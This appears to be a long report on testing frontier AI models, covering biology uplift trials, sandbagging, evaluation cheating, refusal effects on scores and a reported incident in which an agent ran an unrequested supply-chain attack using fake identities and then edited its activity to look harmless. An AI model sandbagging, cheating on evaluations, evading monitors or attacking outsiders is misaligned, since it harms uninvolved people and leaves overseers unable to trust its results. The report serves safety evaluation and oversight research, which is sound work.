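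Red teams rarely make this comparison. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, complain that red-teaming exercises "end as soon as harmful content appears". Nobody then checks whether a user could use the content or could have found it on the web. They would ask how much a model adds to the harm people can do, instead of whether it ever produces dangerous content.

This criticism is a little unfair to red teams, which usually have the narrower job of testing whether safeguards hold, so it makes sense for them to stop once the safeguards fail. But stopping there can lead a developer to overestimate the risk, because one harmful answer may be useless without the other stages, or to underestimate it, because a series of harmless-looking answers may add up to a whole project.

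Vaccaro and colleagues want every study to compare at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The second condition shows whether people are adding anything or just passing on the model's answers. They measure uplift as a ratio. If *H* is how well people do alone and *HAI* how well they do with the model, then

*U* = *HAI* / *H*

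In the invented example, Heron raises the success rate from 5% to 20%, so *U* is 4. If nobody succeeds without the model, *U* is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest level of scrutiny. But in a small trial where success is rare, the control group may have no successes by chance, and a single success with the model would then make *U* infinite. The raw counts should therefore always appear next to the ratio.

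They also consider it worse for a safety trial to miss a real effect than to report one that isn't there, the reverse of the priority in most research. They therefore recommend recruiting enough people to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest dangerous uplift (a fivefold increase, in their example). If a trial finds no significant difference, the researchers should test whether the data rule out a dangerous one.

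### The largest laboratory trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the biggest public trial of this kind in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless stand-in and were taught only safety and, before the random assignment, how to use AI. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

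The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The results for partial progress looked better for AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the share of participants who reached each step was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. They estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

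The trial is decent evidence that models from mid-2025 didn't make novices five times as likely to finish, since the 95% confidence interval for *U* on the main measure runs from 0.24 to 2.62. But the trial is poor evidence against a smaller effect. Before it began, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

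The trial also covered only some of the steps in a complete project. The organisers had already set up the laboratory and bought the materials, and participants did the tasks as separate exercises rather than as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that any participant could have run a complete project alone.

The experts were wrong about which tasks would be hard, and this may be the most useful result for anyone hoping to guard a single bottleneck. The researchers had expected novices to struggle with growing cells because it depends on *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people normally learn by watching someone else, but more than half of the control group succeeded. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than expected.

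### Was it the hands or the advice?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes how SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reanalysed the trial. Their reanalysis makes it harder to believe that a chatbot can't replace laboratory experience, which some readers thought the trial had proved. The researchers read participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, and looked closely at one stage of DNA assembly. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them, which is a problem a computer can solve.

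In the AI group, the success rate for the hands-on laboratory work could have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% suggested by the original analysis. That analysis found that 56 of the 60 people who asked for materials had asked for the right ones, and that 12 of those 56 succeeded. But many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempts, and 12 out of 29 is 41%.

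So bad advice was one of the weak stages. If all 60 people had followed a correct plan and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes, twice the actual number. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who got the plan right may also have been better in the laboratory. It also covers only one of the core tasks. Participants would still have had to produce the virus, which few managed.

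Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. The newer models also handle badly written prompts better, which matters because novices write many of them. A trial with current models could therefore show more uplift even if the participants were no better at hands-on work, but it's hard to say how much more without running one.

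Trials without laboratory work have already found large effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and did biology tasks on a computer, with or without AI. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of expert-level questions, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%.

The two trials are compatible because one mostly measured stages done on a computer, while the other measured a longer chain that also included hands-on work. A developer who saw only the computer-based results would expect a model to help an amateur a great deal, while one who saw only the laboratory result might conclude that it barely helps. The laboratory trial is closer to an actual biological threat, but it tested models that are now more than a year old.

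That delay is a problem for all uplift trials, since developers can release several models in the time it takes to plan, run and analyse a single trial. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how uplift depends on benchmark scores, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction crossed a threshold. This would save a lot of money, but the contrast between the two biology trials suggests that the predictions could be badly wrong for laboratory work. Hardly anyone in Active Site's trial finished the work, even though the models used already had strong benchmark scores.

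### Can one model build another?

According to GovAI, biosecurity researchers at first treated two kinds of AI separately. Chatbots could "raise the floor" by making biological knowledge easier for novices to get. Specialised biological models, such as those that predict protein structures, could "raise the ceiling" by letting experts do things that nobody could do before. Coding agents weaken this division, because a novice could ask an agent to modify or build a specialised tool.

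AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) notes that some developers who restrict access to their tools publish only part of their method, design and data, either to protect a business or to prevent misuse. If a coding agent can rebuild the tool from what they publish, the restriction achieves much less.

AISI and SecureBio tested this together in *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026). They gave coding agents a description of a published biological tool and asked them to build something that did the same job. The agents got either the abstract of the tool's paper or the whole paper, along with the training data, one graphics processor and 12 hours, but no internet access. The researchers then compared the new tool's score with the original's, which they set at 100%.

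They chose three tools of increasing complexity. The simplest is a closed tool for designing molecules, which the researchers don't name because it is commercially sensitive. All four agents matched it, with average scores between 99.2% and 101.6%, and they did about as well working from the abstract as from the full paper. The second tool, ProteinMPNN, designs protein sequences. Claude Opus 5 beat it with a best score of 112.5%, while the best attempts by Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 97.7% and 94.1%. An attempt cost about $13 for the first tool and $19 for the second.

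No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent match came from a program that looked up known structures instead of generating new ones. Claude Opus 5's best attempt scored 60%, and almost all of its proteins lacked a common structural feature that RFdiffusion3 routinely produces.

These results are worrying, but less so than "agents can rebuild restricted tools" would suggest. Only the simplest of the three tools was closed. The other two are public, so the agents may have remembered some of the code from their training, and the researchers found moderate evidence that they did. Each score also covers only one narrow function. An agent that optimises for a single measure can beat the original on it without building a better tool, which is how Muthupandiyan and colleagues interpret the scores above 100%. The agents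 were also given the training data, so the test skips the step of obtaining it, which a developer can block by keeping the data secret.

The researchers also tried Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task, so they used other models. An attacker could do the same, and two of the four agents that complied, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T, have open weights. Fable's refusal would count as a success in a red-team report on Fable, but it wouldn't have stopped anyone from getting the tool.

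People can also use a closed model's outputs to make an open one more dangerous. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that fine-tuning an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's outputs could close about 39% of the performance gap between the open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model. The safeguarded model's developer can't measure this by attacking its own model, because the added danger is in someone else's model.

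Testing every model in combination with every other would be impractical for developers, because there are too many pairs and the list changes every month. A more realistic test would give the attacker the new model, with its safeguards on, and the best open-weight model available, then measure how much further the attacker gets with both than with the open model alone. That difference is the risk the company adds by releasing its model. If Heron's safeguards block the one stage that the open model is bad at, the difference might be small.

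### Who can see the whole chain?

Some misuse that takes many steps is discovered only after a model is released. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding agent. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, describes an operation it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Many of the tasks looked routine when taken one at a time. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check its work.

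Anthropic could reconstruct this because the group was using accounts on Anthropic's servers. It banned the accounts and warned affected organisations. The monitoring worked, though not in time to prevent every intrusion. A red team that tested single requests before release would have had little chance of predicting this misuse.

Other companies are also trying to look for misuse across conversations. OpenAI says that for GPT-6 Astra it improved how its safeguards handle context from several conversations, and that its monitoring takes in more context for users it considers high-risk. The model also applies stricter limits to accounts flagged as higher-risk. In OpenAI's own tests of jailbreaks for hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adds that the model resists jailbreaks better over longer sequences of actions. These changes are sensible, but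 a refusal rate measures how a model responds to requests that it should recognise as forbidden. To test whether monitoring catches misuse spread over many steps, a red team would have to split a project across several conversations and accounts, keep each request plausible, and record how far it got before anybody noticed.

A company that hosts its own model is best placed to spot this kind of misuse, but it sees only what happens on its servers. If an attacker uses two companies' models, each company sees only part of the project. The companies could share information about suspicious accounts, but they would first have to suspect the right ones, and sharing customers' conversations more widely would be a serious invasion of privacy. A company whose model runs inside another firm's app may find the misuse even harder to detect, because it has to work out which requests came from the same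 person.

Outside evaluators can watch every step of a chain in their own simulations, as AISI did on Zero Energy, but they don't normally see what real customers are doing. The victim of an attack sees its effects, and perhaps some traces on the network, but not the requests that led to it. Police may later be able to connect the requests to the attack by asking the AI companies for records.

No company has records of how an attacker uses a model on their own computer. If Heron's criminals move a stage of their project to an open-weight model, Heron's company can see only what they asked before and after that stage, and has to infer the rest.

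## What if the model holds back, cheats or does harm unasked?

Both of Heron's teams treated the model as a passive tool. The capability team assumed Heron would perform as well as it could on the 50 tasks and solve them in the intended way. The red team assumed Heron would do harm only if someone asked for it. Evaluators have now seen real models violate each assumption.

### Can testers recover an ability that a model hides?

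Sandbagging breaks condition A. It is hard to study in ordinary models because nobody knows for certain which of them do it, so researchers build models that deliberately hide an ability, then see whether testers can elicit it.

For *The Elicitation Game*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, researchers trained models to reveal an ability only when the prompt contained a password. They made a standard kind and a new kind designed to be harder to unlock, then tried to recover the ability without the password by prompting, *steering* (adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs) and fine-tuning. On multiple-choice questions, prompting worked on both kinds and steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability in the harder kind. Combining techniques seemed to help, but the researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever testers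 can do it.

Fine-tuning probably worked best because it changes the parameters that cause the model to hide its abilities, whereas a prompt has to work despite them. People can also train models to resist elicitation, which makes failed prompts even weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill. This is a problem for outside evaluators. AISI, for example, often can't fine-tune the models it tests.

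In December 2025, AISI published an *auditing game* that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging. In an auditing game, one team prepares models that may have a hidden flaw, and another team tries to identify the flawed ones. A detection method can miss a model that sandbags or wrongly flag one that doesn't, and testers can count both kinds of error only if someone knows which models sandbag.

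Fine-tuning could easily lead evaluators to conclude wrongly that a model was holding back. Suppose Heron solves 15 tasks, the company trains it on a few worked examples, and it then solves 23. Heron may have been hiding its ability to do the other eight, or the examples may have taught it something. If the company plans to publish the weights, the difference hardly matters, because an attacker could do the same training. It matters more for a closed model, because customers use the version without the extra training. That version has the skill, and might use it at any time, only if Heron was hiding it.

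Models trained to sandbag may also be a poor guide to models that do it without such training. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on AI safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Some of those tasks were red-teaming, so the problem affects red-teaming as well as capability scores. A company that uses a model to attack the company's own safeguards could conclude that they are strong when the model was holding back.

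### What does a cheat do to the score?

A model can also score too high by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not the model intends to deceive. AISI looked for cheating in hacking tests where a model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden on a simulated system. All five models cheated in some runs, though nobody had prompted them to. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates, each based on 475 runs.

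| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked machines that weren't the target, or probed the testing software to see if it leaked the answer. In one badly configured test that was impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

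More capable models didn't cheat more often, so AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how a company trains its model. The true rates may be higher, because AISI used another AI model to read the transcripts, and that model may have missed some cases.

Asking the models didn't work well either. They didn't always admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheat, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI's staff also review transcripts by hand before publishing capability scores, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheat has affected those scores. At METR, cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol significantly affected the model's evaluation.

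Correcting a score for cheating takes some judgement. Suppose Heron solved 23 tasks but found the answers to 4 of them on a website. Removing those 4 leaves 19, just under the threshold of 20. That seems right, because no website will have the answers for attacking a real company's network. But if Heron got the 4 flags by breaking into the computer that ran the test, it showed the sort of skill the company was worried about, and a criminal wouldn't care that the method was against the rules. Heron might also have solved the tasks properly without the shortcut, so the best correction is to close the loophole and run the 4 tasks again.

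### Failures that weren't failures

Refusals, by contrast, lower scores. In an earlier study, AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from hacking tests of nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model had ten attempts at each of 71 tasks. Staff read a sample of the failures, then used keyword searches and another AI model to look for the same problems in the other transcripts.

One model, which AISI doesn't name, refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It often typed its refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A usage-policy warning appeared in 31% of another model's transcripts.

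Ten attempts per task were probably not enough to fix this, because the model's refusals seem to have clustered on particular tasks. If refusals were random and happened 30% of the time, the chance of ten in a row would be less than one in 100,000. But on seven of ten tasks that no model solved, this model barely used the tools it needed for hacking. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether the model could do the tasks it had refused.

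Three older models had a less obvious problem, which AISI calls soft refusal. They started a task, then declared it impossible, asked the user for help, or wrote long summaries and stopped using their tools. A soft refusal is harder to classify than a flat one because a model that gives up may be unable to solve the task. AISI's check of ten unsolved tasks found almost no soft refusals in either developer's newest model. The review showed that some scores were unreliable, but it didn't establish the correct scores because it didn't determine how many failures better prompts would have turned into successes.

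Reading transcripts catches both kinds of error, and it can also reveal behaviour that has nothing to do with the score.

### An attack that nobody requested

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, the traffic came from an AI agent in a routine hacking test. The agent was supposed to find a flag on a cyber range, but it had gone onto the internet and tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project unconnected to the test. This is a *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker tries to reach a target through software the target might use.

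The agent, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases the attempt failed only because people were vigilant.

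AISI ran the test 122 times on seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. Some runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The rate of 9 in 43 is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would take such actions when working alone.

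AISI's own choices made the attack possible. It had switched off the developers' classifiers and given the agents open internet access, as was common in capability evaluations. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary with models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could only solve the task by going beyond its intended scope. But agents also went beyond the scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake is only part of the explanation.

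Like Heron's break-in to the neighbouring machine, this was a kind of harm that neither of the two usual tests is designed to find. It wasn't an escape from a sandbox, the sealed environment in which agents run, because AISI had left the connection open. It also wasn't misuse, because the testers had asked for legitimate work.

### Did Mythos 5 think the victims were real?

During the test, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". If it reasonably took them for characters in an exercise, the incident would mostly show that the test needed clearer instructions. AISI's October follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested this explanation.

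They took the agent's compacted history from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with a program imitating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when left to continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 added facts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%). The explicit instruction helped a great deal, which supports the view that AISI should have given one, though 12% is still a high failure rate for such an instruction.

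Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would do harm. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw clear evidence of a gap between answers and actions in just three models, all from Anthropic.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 showed a form of "motivated reasoning", in which it leaned towards conclusions that would let it finish the task. For example, it inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Lack of ability doesn't explain these bad arguments, since Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. All the clearly invalid arguments favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated.

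The last point is weaker than it looks, because the maintainer really was human. A model arguing for the truth therefore had good evidence and less need of bad arguments. A merely careless model might also have made most of its mistakes when arguing for the false side. The difference between what Mythos 5 answered and what it did is better evidence that something was wrong, because it doesn't depend on judging the quality of an argument. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the difference arose because training favoured finishing tasks, but they didn't have the information about Anthropic's training they needed to check this.

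Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day as AISI's follow-up and covers the same nine runs. The two groups did their own analyses but discussed their findings along the way, so their reports are not fully independent evidence. AISI has given METR the transcripts for an independent review.

### Was this one laboratory's mistake?

Other organisations had similar incidents that summer. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed incidents on the same day as AISI. OpenAI had already disclosed an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and METR published an investigation of it on 26 August. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) cites METR's investigation and AISI's own incident as evidence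 that agents don't always behave as their developers intend.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real third-party systems, all during tests built by one outside partner. Their behavior was more excusable than Mythos 5's at AISI because the testers had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, when a configuration error had in fact connected them to the internet.

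Anthropic's search for these cases also shows how easily an evaluator can overlook them. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using Claude to read the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no others as serious. This is reassuring about how common such incidents were, especially since most models in tests had no internet access to abuse. But Anthropic has said that its routine monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of these incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made the actions look justified. An AI reviewer could make the same mistake when searching old transcripts.

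### Testing what a model tends to do

These incidents show the need for a propensity test, which Heron's company lacked. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to specific capabilities. Some propensity tests use harmful requests, as a red team does. To find harm that nobody asked for, testers give the model a legitimate task, leave a harmful route open and count how often the model takes it.

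The two kinds of team also need different statistics. A capability team may need only one success in 50 attempts to show that a skill exists. A propensity team measures how often the model misbehaves in realistic conditions, and pushing the model hard would distort the result. Low rates still matter because companies run models so often. If a model did something dangerous in 0.3% of comparable tasks, it would do so about 300 times in 100,000 customer tasks.

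After the incident, AISI built a propensity test with 100 simulated hacking challenges. In each, an agent had already failed several times and could reach outsiders who had no part in the task. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models with the cyber classifiers off and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also looked at why the models stopped when they didn't try this.

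| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
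| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Both models had a rate of zero, but their stated reasons differed. Opus 5.5's transcripts mostly contained the reason a developer would want, while GPT-5.5's mostly contained predictions that the attack would fail. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 with the same tendencies might find an attack that works, so a company that looked only at the rate would be too confident in GPT-5.5. The reasons are only a rough guide, because transcripts often contained several.

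GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to interpret. AISI had tested the model before its public release, and Constantin (2026) reported a similar rate in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, as Mythos 5 had done in the real incident. But in 89% of its runs in the October study, Astra correctly wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave better if it thought real people were involved.

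A test can overestimate the danger if the model thinks its surroundings are simulated, because it may attack more freely when nobody would get hurt. The test can also underestimate the danger, because a model that thinks someone is testing its behaviour may be more careful than usual. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs. Anthropic's later models suspected one much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models behave better or are better at recognising a test.

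They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because models are not good at telling fiction from reality. Mythos 5 used the same excuse about a real person, and if a model guesses wrong, it harms someone who never agreed to take part. This weakens the objection that hacking a fictional person harms nobody and that a hacking exercise invites some bad behaviour.

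OpenAI's own tests were more favourable to GPT-6 Astra, finding it less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, whereas AISI's simulations put Astra at 32% and Sol at 7%. Both findings can be right, since OpenAI's covers many situations and AISI's covers one unusually tempting kind with the classifiers off. Astra was also much more likely than Sol to say its tool results were fake. Still, a good overall record doesn't cancel a bad result in one dangerous situation, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) itself cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. OpenAI now lists unauthorised actions by the model alongside malicious users as a pathway to severe cyber harm that its safeguards have to cover.

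### Safer tests are less like real attacks

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. In August, it promised that its teams would have to justify internet access each time instead of getting it by default. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes three changes AISI had made by 1 October. Its teams now have tighter controls on internet access, monitor evaluations as they run, and have reassessed how they design the tests and their environments. After making these changes, AISI resumed most of its testing.

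OpenAI went further with its internal models, moving training and evaluation into offline environments, as described in *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026). It also had its strongest models attack the boundaries of these environments, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Isolating a model is evidently difficult, so a company should test its containment before relying on it.

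These changes can make a model look less capable than it is. AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker has it and can download a new tool or look up a flaw published that morning. If Heron solves 23 tasks online but only 17 offline, a company that tests it offline will put it below the threshold of 20, even though its customers can use the internet. This breaks condition A in the same way as a low token budget.

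Capability tests can probably manage without open internet access. Testers can install common tools in advance, keep local copies of manuals and software libraries, and allow connections to a short list of sites. Offline testing also removes one source of error, since a model can't search the web for the solution. To estimate how much the restrictions still lower performance, a team could run an older, less dangerous model with and without open access, then leave a wider margin below the threshold. The margin should be generous, because the newest models may benefit more from the internet than older ones.

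Propensity tests need people the model could harm, and evaluators cannot ethically expose real strangers to it. They have to use simulations instead, which capable models increasingly detect. For this reason, AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of part of its October study and is trying to make its simulations more realistic.

Evaluators could instead keep the models connected to the real internet and monitor them closely. In July, AISI's general security monitoring detected the unsanctioned behaviour on the 28th, three days after it began. Monitoring built for the test should be faster, but Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, quotes a warning from Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that detection after the fact won't be enough. AISI's pre-deployment tests also indicate that several properties that make models possible to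 monitor are weakening. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade monitors of their written reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. It therefore makes sense to keep the most capable models offline and accept a less realistic test, unless the threat model depends on live internet access.

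## How do AI companies divide the two tests?

Heron's company measured what its model could do, added safeguards because the score was over the threshold, attacked the safeguards and released the product. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work in roughly the same order. Each has published a framework in which it names dangerous abilities in advance and commits to stronger protection once a model has them. The capability result therefore affects both whether a model gets strong safeguards and how thoroughly anyone tests them.

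### From a test score to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It defines two thresholds for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model at "High" significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at "Critical" creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even while developing it.

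Before a release, staff run automated tests. Each has an *indicative threshold*, a score OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the real one. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or red-teaming by experts. (OpenAI, like Anthropic in 2023, counts some red-teaming as capability evaluation.)

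If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen and the evidence that safeguards would prevent it. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or changing the plan. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. A board committee oversees the process.

### What the three companies promise

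OpenAI's promise about elicitation is close to condition A. Its tests should approximate everything the attacker in the threat model could get from the model. Testers should use the highest settings, the best scaffolds available and a version that rarely refuses. Whether they also fine-tune the model depends on the access OpenAI expects people to have, and the framework's example is a model whose weights OpenAI plans to release. For a closed model, OpenAI relies on security to prevent someone from stealing the model and retraining it. If OpenAI later lets customers fine-tune the model, it has to consider whether its earlier reports still apply.

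OpenAI imagines different attackers at different thresholds. In biology, the High threshold concerns novices with basic technical training who want to make a known threat, and the Critical threshold concerns experts who want to make a new one. In hacking, OpenAI defines Critical by what the model can do without human help, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems.

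Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow them. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, has misuse levels for weapons of mass destruction, hacking and harmful manipulation. The framework covers AI research and misalignment separately, and one level concerns whether a model could avoid oversight (stealth) and recognise its own circumstances (situational awareness).

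OpenAI once tracked persuasion too, but dropped it from its framework in 2025 because the harm didn't fit its definition of severe. It now handles persuasion through usage rules. An ability outside a framework has no threshold, so the framework doesn't require anyone to test for it. Helping with mass fraud could be one such ability. A model that helped criminals take $1,000 each from 100,000 people would cause $100 million in damage, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI counts as severe. OpenAI has other protections for smaller harms, but they don't include the same two-stage test.

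Anthropic has changed its approach the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy matched levels of ability to levels of protection, called AI Safety Levels, and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't provide the protection in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, is organised around Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap and covers the old levels in an appendix.

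The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's rewrite of its policy broke promises people had relied on, and that the new policy's basic principle is flexibility. Flexibility has some merit, since nobody in 2023 could have known which tests would still be informative three years later. But a company can more easily excuse itself from a flexible rule than a fixed one when it is under commercial pressure, which is when outsiders most need the rule to hold.

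All three companies make the final decision themselves. Since April, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewer. All three companies have also signed the EU's Code of Practice, so the Code's commitment on elicitation binds them whatever their own frameworks require.

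OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI announces the change, and that it stays more protective than the competitor. This is the marginal-risk argument from the debate over open weights, and it has the same weakness, since small reductions in safeguards add up.

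### GPT-6 Astra, step by step

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, from tests over the previous few days. OpenAI tightened controls on internal use and paused any work with the model that didn't meet them. It later concluded that the model did reach Critical, and released it on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra.

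The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. Astra's system card describes many safeguards but gives no general standard that outsiders could check them against. It summarises an internal report that OpenAI says led its leadership to judge the safeguards sufficient.

In biology, OpenAI used four tests for the High threshold.

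| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two of the thresholds on its actual answers, and a third only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct. This correction added 16 questions to its score on the 60-question tacit knowledge test. The correction errs on the safe side, but it doesn't meet the framework's commitment to test a version that hardly ever refuses. It also makes progress hard to measure, because Astra refused more than earlier models. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's corrected scores to safety training, not to greater ability.

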